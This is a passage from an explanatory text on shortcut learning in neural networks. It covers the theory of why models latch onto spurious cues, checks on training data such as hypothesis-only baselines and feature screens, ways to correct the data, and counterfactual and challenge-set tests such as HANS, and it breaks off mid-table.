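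To look for this in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that opposed it. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained with the duplicates still relied more on the cue than networks trained without them, on both handwritten digits and small photographs.

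The other cause, *geometric skew*, would remain even after endless training. A large group usually contains some hard examples, while a small group may not. Suppose that in a few majority examples the core feature is faint, at 0.2 × y instead of 1 × y, and that all the minority examples are clear. A model that used only the core feature would need a weight of 5 to give the faint examples a margin of 1. But the cue can carry the faint majority examples, so the conditions become

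0.2w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1

The smallest solution is w₁ = 1.67 and w₂ = 0.22, so the model permanently relies on the cue. It classifies all the training data correctly but misclassifies a faint example with a reversed cue, which has a margin of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

Nagarajan and colleagues found the same thing in real images. The size of the weights needed to separate two classes of digits or photographs grew with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more rare and difficult ones. Fitting a small minority without the cue therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the full dataset without it.

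Copying minority examples ten times reduces the statistical skew but not the geometric skew. To reduce the geometric skew, the developer needs new minority examples, including difficult ones such as a half-hidden duck in a car park.

### Gradient starvation

The shrinking pull in the worked example also slows learning of the core feature. By step 50 the cue has given the majority a margin of about 3, so the pull from each majority example has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. These examples all contain the core feature, but they now do little to increase its weight. Half of the remaining pull on the core weight comes from the minority, which is only 5% of the data. The core weight is 0.67 at this step, whereas it would have been about 1.50 without the cue.

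In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which one feature appears more often than another, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. They called this *gradient starvation*.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified setting with two labels, two coupled features of unequal strength and a network wide enough to behave like a linear function of its weights.

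They also show that a small change in the data can trigger it. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and drew a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

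Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is the one the network is meant to learn, starving the others keeps the network from learning accidental patterns in the training set. The same process can therefore prevent overfitting in one case and make a network learn the background instead of the bird in another, and nothing in the training process distinguishes the two.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

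Researchers can use the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) to calculate which patterns a network will learn first. The NTK measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It equals the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs.

For the two-weight model, the kernel is core × core′ + cue × cue′. It is 1 + 9 = 10 for two majority examples with the same label, so a step on one helps the other. It is 1 − 9 = −8 for a majority and a minority example with the same label, so each step on the majority example pushes the minority example towards the wrong answer.

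The *eigenfunctions* of the kernel are patterns of output across the data that training adjusts independently of one another, and the *eigenvalue* of each is its speed. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t the training time. The two-weight model has two patterns:

- core + 3.27 × cue, with eigenvalue 9.83
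- core − 0.31 × cue, with eigenvalue 0.17

The top pattern has the same sign as the cue in every example, so it is the shortcut. The other pattern is close to zero on majority examples and large on minority examples, so it supplies the correction. The model learns the correction about 56 times more slowly than the shortcut.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, develop this idea for linear networks and data that fall into clusters. They show that features linked to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from zero. They also ask what remains after training has finished. If the centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster's direction has an influence on the final output of

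πd / (v + πd²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 95% of the data and one with 5%, both with d = 1. If the variance is 0.5, their influences are 0.66 and 0.09. If it is 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears. The large cluster dominates in the end only because examples within each cluster differ from one another.

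Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy for gradient starvation that penalises large outputs, so that the network stops increasing its margins. Lim and colleagues prove that under a very strong penalty, a linear network gives its features the same relative influence as it would under squared error. The formula shows that this can still favour the larger cluster, so margin maximisation can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

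They also tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. The shortcut labelling aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions than the correct labelling did. But the researchers found the shortcut labelling from the trained network's answers on the test data, so the result shows that the measure matches what the network had already learned, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made before training.

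Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only linear networks and idealised clusters, and that their result about speed assumes infinite width. They also note that a cluster centre further from zero raises a feature's eigenvalue but can lower its influence on the final answer, so learning speed is an imperfect guide to what the trained network uses. They add that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

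### Why a larger network can do worse on the minority

A network with enough weights to fit every training example can memorise the minority of examples without the shortcut instead of learning the core feature, even though it may have room for both that feature and the cue. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), examines this problem, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the same risk.

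Suppose the cue is wrong in 50 of a dataset's 1,000 examples (the minority examples). The core feature is noisy, so the best rule based on it is wrong in 100, spread evenly over the data. A network that must fit every training example can follow the cue and memorise 50 exceptions, or follow the core feature and memorise 100. If training favours memorising fewer examples, the network will follow the cue. On new data it will then misclassify nearly every minority example, but its average accuracy will still be about 95%, compared with 90% for the core rule.

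Now suppose the developer tries to protect the minority by counting each of its examples 19 times, so that both groups have equal weight. A small network that can't memorise now has an error of 50% if it follows the cue and 10% if it follows the core feature, so it learns the core feature. The large network can reach zero error either way, so despite the extra weight it can still follow the cue and memorise the 50 exceptions. The large network then has the lower *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst.

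This argument depends on the core feature being noisy, since a perfect core rule has no exceptions to memorise. The effect of network size also varies across experiments. Extra depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, networks with one or two hidden layers and 100 to 300 units per layer all ignored the better features. These networks were trained on labelled examples alone, and pretraining can change which features are available before that training begins.

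### What a developer can predict before training

Developers can check some of this in advance for a cue they have already identified, by counting how well it predicts the label and how many minority examples (those where the cue and label disagree) the data contains. If there are none, nothing in the data contradicts the cue, and the model will probably use it unless the core feature is much easier to extract. If there are some, it helps to check whether they include difficult cases.

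Availability is harder to measure, but a short experiment can estimate it roughly. The developer can train one small model with the cue masked and another with the core feature masked, then compare how quickly they learn. If the model that sees only the cue learns much faster, the full model is at risk of relying on the cue. The test requires masking each feature without masking the other, which is possible for a background or a hospital's stamp on an X-ray but not for features that cannot be separated. It can also mislead, because the feature that is learned faster may not have more influence on the final model.

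The theories predict the direction of a change better than its size. Shrinking the background, adding hard minority examples or weakening the correlation should all reduce reliance on the cue. None of the theories predicts how accurate a particular large network will be on ducks in car parks.

They also can't identify a cue that nobody has thought of. This problem is worse for systems that choose their own actions, such as agents that use software tools, because they can reach situations outside any dataset. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm one group even when groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

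Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in photographs. They tinted most of the training pictures blue and a few green, with no link between the tint and the animal. When they tinted all the test pictures green, the ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the failure to a correlation, invisible in the pictures, between the label and a particular component of the difference between two colour channels. A developer who had counted tints against labels before training would not have found this correlation.

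## Checking and correcting the training data

Some checks on the data can warn of a spurious correlation that nobody thought to look for. The developer trains a small, throwaway model on a question it should not be able to answer, and a good score suggests that the data contains such a correlation.

### Train on part of the input

Language researchers made this check well known through *natural language inference* (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise that two dogs are running through a field entails that there are animals outdoors and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the label, since pets sometimes sit on couches.

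Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this on SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers read a photo caption, the premise, and wrote a hypothesis for each label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67.0% right, against a baseline of 34.3% from always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

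In a rough model of the 67% accuracy, a share s of the hypotheses completely reveal their labels, and the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest. Then s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.67, so s is about half.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added a negation. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a reason, and for an entailment, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The example in the workers' instructions didn't add a negation, but it did show the other two habits, and Gururangan and colleagues think it probably primed the workers.

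Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The scores below are for the test sets, except MultiNLI's, which are for the development set.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs (approx.) | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
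| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |

On SPR, the network beat the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). The largest relative gains over always choosing the most common label were on SNLI, where the score doubled, and MultiNLI, where it rose by more than half. Both datasets use hypotheses that people were asked to write.

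The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to learn the clues. This seems likely for SICK at least, because Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and other word-level features strongly predicted its labels. A low score from a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is clean. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, for its hypothesis-only baseline, which should detect more clues.

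A high score doesn't always mean the data is flawed, either. One hypothesis in SciTail, a dataset of school science questions, is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A model that knows some biology could guess the label without the premise, and Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. To tell whether a high score reflects a flaw, someone has to check what information the partial model uses.

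The score also doesn't measure how much a model given the whole input will rely on the clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone and examples it had not. The best of three models given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits this explanation, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. A model that ignored the premise could also hardly reach 72.7% on that group.

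The same test works on sound. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, examined the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. They trained a speech model on only the silences in the recordings, and it identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy. The same method got 57.3% on silences from a Mandarin dataset. Another model, trained on the participants' speech, classified 83.1% of the recordings correctly when tested on the interviewers' speech. Background noise and other recording conditions probably differed between participants with and without the disease.

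To check images for shortcuts, a developer can mask the region that matters and train a model on the rest. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the model's scores showed no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The researchers warn that shortcuts can be harder to detect in such photographs. Masking can't isolate a cue that lies in the same place as the core feature.

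### Test whether a model can recognise the source

Many datasets combine examples from several hospitals, websites or photographers. If a model can tell these sources apart, it can use the source as a cue. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this with a task called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in one dataset, and another had many racing cars.

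These differences matter when a model is used on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and measured their average precision, a score that is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The mean score was 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Larger datasets did not end the problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three huge collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. It was correct for 84.7% of new images. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to distinguish three random samples from a single collection. It could memorise small training sets, but it scored about 33%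 on new images, the rate expected from guessing.

They then tested whether the network used the content of the pictures or technical traces such as compression. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more after they blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, so they concluded that technical traces were not the main explanation.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them all to the same dimensions leaves traces that depend on the original size. The researchers fed meaningless computer-generated textures to three networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. Of 1,000 textures that started at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the researchers trained networks on images first shrunk to 112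 pixels and then enlarged to 224, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

The textures are good evidence that the networks use size. The drop after shrinking is harder to interpret, because shrinking also destroys real detail, and 68% is still twice the chance level.

Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the collections hardly differ in content. They sorted the images into three clusters using features from a pretrained vision network, without the source labels. The clusters matched the sources only 47% of the time. But clustering finds the largest divisions in the data, such as people versus landscapes, so it can miss smaller differences in content between the collections. A linear classifier trained with the source labels identified the source from the same features 66.9% of the time. Some of that accuracy may again come from traces of size, so it is still unclear how much content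 contributes. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tries to identify exactly what such differences are.

A developer may not need to settle this, since a model can use either kind of difference. It matters more whether the source predicts the label. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80% of patients are ill and half from one where 20% are. A model that identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time, and calls every patient it places in the first hospital ill and the rest healthy, will be right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time without using any sign of the disease. If 50% of patients were ill at both hospitals, the same rule would be right 50% of the time.

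### Try to predict something absurd

Another check keeps the inputs but replaces the label with something the inputs shouldn't reveal. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained a small image network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Their dataset contained more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

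A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats, so the network must have learned other features that correlate with diet in this dataset. The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and to clinics' markers on the images. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, their attempts to remove such cues were "only marginally successful", because the network then used others. It could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

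This is a useful warning about how much irrelevant information an image contains, but it does not show that a model trained on the same X-rays to detect arthritis would use that information. Some of the 0.73 could also come from real anatomy, because men and women differ in both how much beer they drink and the size of their knees.

A developer can distinguish between these explanations by shuffling the answers about beer among the patients of each clinic. This preserves each clinic's share of beer drinkers but breaks any link between the answers and individual knees. If a new network trained on the shuffled answers predicts them as well as the original network predicted the real ones, the clinic explains the original's success. Since each patient has about five X-rays on average, all of a patient's images should go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the network may get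 a test image right by matching it to a training image of the same patient's knee.

### Screen single features against the label

The checks above can reveal that a dataset has a problem without identifying the cue. For features that a computer can list, such as words, a statistical screen can name candidates. Gardner and colleagues proposed one based on their criterion that no single word should predict the label. For each word, the screen calculates

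z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from p₀, so z is the number of such deviations between p̂ and p₀.

When a dataset has thousands of words, some will look suspicious by chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a dataset for testing commonsense knowledge, handles this with a Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance level of 0.01 by the 3,852 words tested. A word is then flagged only if its z-score is above about 4.7 or below about -4.7. Without the correction, about 39 harmless words would be flagged. The test also skips words that occur fewer than 20 times, and it flagged 83 words in total.

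Take an invented NLI dataset with the same number of words and three equally common labels, so that p₀ is 1/3.

| Word | n | Share with the label tested | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 60 | 80% contradiction | 7.7 | Flagged |
| people | 6,000 | 37.3% entailment | 6.6 | Flagged |
| sleeping | 300 | 43.3% contradiction | 3.7 | Not flagged |
| guitar | 12 | 75% neutral | 3.1 | Too rare to test |

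The first two words have similar values of z, but "nobody" appears in few sentences and strongly predicts their label, while "people" appears in many and barely predicts it. "Sleeping" goes unflagged only because the dataset is small. With ten times as much data and the same shares, its z would be 11.6. It is therefore better to use z to discard chance results, and then rank the remaining words by how strongly they predict the label and how many examples they affect. Poliak and colleagues do something similar when they count the sentences that contain at least one word whose share is above a given level.

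The screen works for any property someone can record, including sentence length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. For medical images, the properties screened should include the scanner, the hospital and the date. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, mentions a case where the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

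Screening features one at a time misses those that predict the label only in combination. Suppose one hospital scans its sickest patients on machine A and the rest on machine B, while another hospital does the reverse. If the four groups are the same size, neither the hospital nor the machine predicts illness on its own, but together they predict it well. The screen also can't separate spurious correlations from relevant ones. In restaurant reviews, it may flag both "pizza" and "amazing" as predictors of a positive rating, though only "amazing" expresses an opinion. Someone who knows the task still has to review the flagged features.

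### Rebalance the data or remove the cue

Once a developer has identified a spurious cue, the simplest correction is to make it equally common under every label. In the invented dataset, suppose "nobody" occurs in 48 contradictions, 6 entailments and 6 neutral hypotheses. The developer can delete 42 of the contradictions or write 42 new hypotheses containing "nobody" for each of the other labels. Deleting takes less work, but it discards what a model could learn from the rest of those sentences and may unbalance other words. The developer can instead give rare groups more weight in training, which avoids deleting anything but adds no new cases.

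Gururangan and colleagues prefer balancing the data to removing sentences that contain clues to the label, because the problem is how often each kind of sentence occurs, not the sentences themselves. They suggest giving crowd workers different prompts or training, or running a model during collection to flag writing strategies the workers overuse.

Mixing sources can also help. Liu and He trained one network on equal parts of six image collections, using the same total number of images as for networks trained on one collection. Its average error over all six was 1.87, compared with 1.91 to 2.25 for the single-collection networks. But on each collection, the network trained only on that collection did best. More varied text likewise reduced the hypothesis-only score from 69.0% on SNLI to 55.5% on MultiNLI, though that is still far above the score for always giving the most common label.

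Researchers can sometimes remove the cue itself. Liu and colleagues reduced the steady background noise in the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on whole recordings. To check whether the cleaning had damaged the speech, they applied the same steps to the Mandarin recordings, where accuracy hardly changed (81% before and 80.7% after). The 82% figure is therefore probably closer to how accurately the disease can be detected from speech.

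Removal worked here because one kind of cue dominated and a standard tool could reduce it. It helped much less with the knee X-rays, which contained many cues. Researchers who remove a cue should repeat the partial-input test, because a score that stays high means other cues remain.

### Filter out the easy examples

A developer who doesn't know which cue is spurious can use a simple model to filter the training data. If the simple model predicts an example correctly, the example may contain a shortcut, and the developer can remove that example. AFLite, a filtering method that Saleknia and Sabokrou describe, works in rounds, each of which removes the examples that a simple model predicts most easily.

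Gururangan and colleagues explain how filtering can backfire. Suppose 60 hypotheses contain "nobody", and a weak model labels them all "contradiction". It gets 48 right, and the filter removes them. The word now occurs only in the 12 entailment and neutral hypotheses, so it perfectly predicts that the answer is *not* contradiction. Further rounds of filtering might eliminate this reversed cue, but only by removing the remaining 12 examples, which would leave no training examples containing the word.

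Some examples are also easy because they reflect a real relation, such as a dog being an animal, and a model that never sees simple cases of that relation may not learn it. Filtering is safer for making a harder test set, because nobody trains on the result. Gururangan and colleagues used their split this way.

### Write edited examples with the opposite label

An editor can keep an example that contains a cue and add a second version of it, changing only what is needed to make the opposite label correct. "The pizza was amazing" might become "The pizza was greasy". In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers do this for film reviews and NLI sentences.

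Suppose 900 of 1,000 reviews that mention pizza are positive. If editors add a copy of each review, changed to reverse its sentiment but still mentioning pizza, there will be 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that mention pizza, and the word will no longer predict sentiment. The same is true of every word the editors leave unchanged, including words that nobody suspected of causing a problem.

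Editing reviews to reverse their labels doesn't balance the words that the editors change. Suppose "not" appeared in 100 of the original reviews, half of them negative, and stays in their twins. If the editors then turn 300 other positive reviews negative by adding "not", the word occurs in 500 reviews, of which 400 are negative, giving a z of about 13. The edits have replaced one shortcut with another. SNLI workers often used negation, which suggests that people working quickly will often make this kind of edit. Running the feature screen on the edited data would reveal the new shortcut, and the developer could then ask for other kinds of edit.

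Software can also make edited copies of training examples. *RoentMod* describes a model that adds signs of a chosen disease to a chest X-ray. The researchers used it to test existing models and to train one of their own. Even their own model gave pneumonia a higher score after RoentMod added only oedema (fluid in the lungs). The two conditions can look alike, so part of that rise may be reasonable. Like a human editor, an image generator can also add signs that nobody asked for, so a radiologist should check a sample of the edited images.

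### Prune a few influential examples

A few examples can cause a shortcut. In the two-weight model from the previous section, a few majority examples with a faint core feature gave the cue a permanent weight of 0.22. If the developer deletes them, the maximum-margin solution goes back to a core weight of 1 and a cue weight of 0. To find such examples in real data, the developer could train a model with the cue masked and list the majority examples it gets wrong.

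Pruning has the drawback of removing hard cases, such as half-hidden ducks, and the final model will have to classify more of them. Adding equally faint minority examples would also bring the cue's weight to zero, with a core weight of 5, while keeping the hard cases in the data. Pruning makes more sense when the developer can't get new examples or when the hard cases are mislabeled.

Pruning has to come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways to make trained networks forget a few training examples that contained a spurious pattern. One was to continue training without those examples for 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training. The other was to estimate the examples' combined influence on the network and correct for it. After either method, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before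 on all three datasets.

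## Testing a trained model on changed inputs and in new places

Checks on the data can show that a cue predicts the label, but the trained model may not use that cue. The most direct test is to change only that cue in an input and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Change the cue and nothing else

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia model relies on a marker that technicians put on X-rays from a portable machine. They take this machine to patients who are too ill to walk, so the marker predicts illness. A *counterfactual test* of this suspicion has four steps:

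1. Collect X-rays that have the marker and that the model did not see in training.
2. Make a copy of each, with the marker erased and the lungs untouched.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. For each pair, take the predicted probability of pneumonia for the copy and subtract the one for the original.

The quantity to report is the average of these differences, with a confidence interval:

Δp = average of [p(label | edited copy) − p(label | original)]

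Here "label" means the answer associated with the cue. If Δp is −12 percentage points, the model could be giving the label a slightly lower probability on every X-ray or completely reversing its answer on about one in eight. The developer should therefore also report how often the answer flips.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is s, a 95% confidence interval of ±h takes about

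n = (1.96 × s / h)²

pairs. With an s of 30 points, that means 35 pairs for ±10 points, 139 for ±5 and 385 for ±3. The same numbers apply to a flip rate near 10%, which also has a standard deviation of 30 points. If no answer flips in 100 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Several edits of the same X-ray aren't independent, so they should count as one pair.

The main risk is that the edit changes more than the cue. Erasing a marker may leave a smooth patch unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the patch. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a similar problem in natural language inference (NLI), the task with premises and hypotheses. Deleting the nouns lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MultiNLI by 28.2 points, but it also raised the share of examples given one particular answer from 38% to 65%. Correcting for this shift reduced the drop to 20.9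 points, so the shift accounted for about a quarter of the original drop.

The developer can measure such side effects with a control edit. If erasing the marker gives a Δp of −12 and erasing an equally large patch of empty background gives −4, the marker accounts for about 8 points. The developer can also add the marker to X-rays that lack it, where a rise in the predicted probability can't be the result of erasing a patch.

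Someone also has to check that the correct answer is still the same after the edit, preferably without knowing the original answer. If 10% of the edits accidentally turn an entailment into a neutral pair, a perfect model will stop predicting entailment for those pairs, and Δp will be about −10 points even though the model uses no shortcut.

### Screen the cues before editing

Good edits take work, so it makes sense to rule out unlikely cues first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both steps for text classifiers. They gave GPT-4o MultiNLI examples without labels and had it describe possible cues, each as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. Removing duplicates and faulty programs cut the 625 suggestions to 172, and statistical tests against the labels, followed by a ranking, left ten. They then examined BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI,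 with three training runs of each.

The screening step uses examples in which the cue predicts the wrong label. For instance, negation in the hypothesis predicts contradiction, so the step uses examples that have a negation but are not contradictions. Negation passes if the model answers "contradiction" significantly more often on these examples than when there is no negation. All ten cues passed on both models.

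This step needs no edits, but examples with the cue may also differ from the others in other ways. For example, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise may be close to an entailment, and a model could misjudge it for that reason.

In the second step, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. A program checked that the cue was gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the relation without knowing the intended label, and GPT-4o got feedback on the edits that failed. A cue counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the change was significant at the 0.01 level. Nine of the ten cues met this standard on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table lists five of them, with the shifts for BERT.

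| Cue | Label it predicts | Pairs | Δp (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
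| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Of the ten cues, the one in the last row had the strongest statistical link to its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true in general, but this cue is a poor example because its result is inconclusive. Its Δp is about the same as that for negation, which they confirmed with 421 pairs. With only 27 pairs, the confidence interval for this cue runs from roughly −17 to +2 points, and the test would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. About 120 pairs would give an 80% chance of confirming it at their 0.01 level.

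The edits may also exaggerate some effects. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Of the 50 NLI edits, 45 did, under a strict reading that counts a change from "never" to "rarely" as a failure. By the calculation above, a 10% failure rate could produce a Δp of up to −10 points, well past the 3-point threshold. But RoBERTa's output hardly changed on the same edits for the cue in the fourth row, so label changes can't have been common there unless RoBERTa failed to detect them. For the cues that affected both models, the test would be worth repeating on edits that people have checked.

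Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 cues they could test met the standard. The edits had to leave the review just as negative, so the model could still rely on the rest of the review. The result shows only that the models did not depend on those words.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten cues met the standard. Removing names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest shift, 67 points, but a toxicity classifier arguably should react to insults. Because a counterfactual test measures only whether a model uses a cue, the owner of the task still has to decide whether the model should be allowed to use it.

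When several cues occurred in one comment, GPT-4o removed them together, so each shift is an upper limit on what that cue contributes. When it removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten still passed on BERT. The method also covers only cues that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences in topic or style. The language-model calls for the whole NLI analysis cost only $9.54.

### HANS, a test set where the shortcut fails

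A developer who wants to compare many models can write a fixed *challenge set*, in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built for NLI, tests three rules that a model might use to predict entailment:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
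- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These rules usually work in MultiNLI. Its training set has 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn them as a separate pattern and still apply the rule elsewhere.

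McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. For each rule, half the examples support it and half contradict it. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% right where the rules gave the correct answer. Where they gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. The average over all six groups is about 55%, which looks like guessing between two answers. Only the separate group scores show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time.

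McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to crowd workers to test whether its difficulty could explain BERT's errors. The workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% human accuracy that other researchers had measured on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder. But they did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Difficulty alone would not explain why BERT's errors were almost all in one of these two categories.

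BERT might also have failed because it could not represent the grammar that the examples depend on. To test this, the researchers added 30,000 examples from the same templates to its training data, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored close to 100% on HANS, so it could learn the distinctions, but MultiNLI contained too few examples that required them.

That near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well the retrained model handles other sentences. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data. One omitted template used passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, while the training data still had passives that do not. BERT got 0% on this template, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". A challenge set is therefore a fair test only if the model wasn't trained on its templates.

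Test results from one training run may not hold for another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares BERT models from different training runs that had similar scores on the ordinary test. On sentences that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer therefore has to test the model that people will use, and test it again after retraining.

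### Later models on HANS

Later models did better, though unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested large language models on HANS with an instruction but no examples. The table compares some of their results with BERT's and with those of the RoBERTa models in UNMASK. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on MultiNLI.

| Model | Accuracy where the rules are right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
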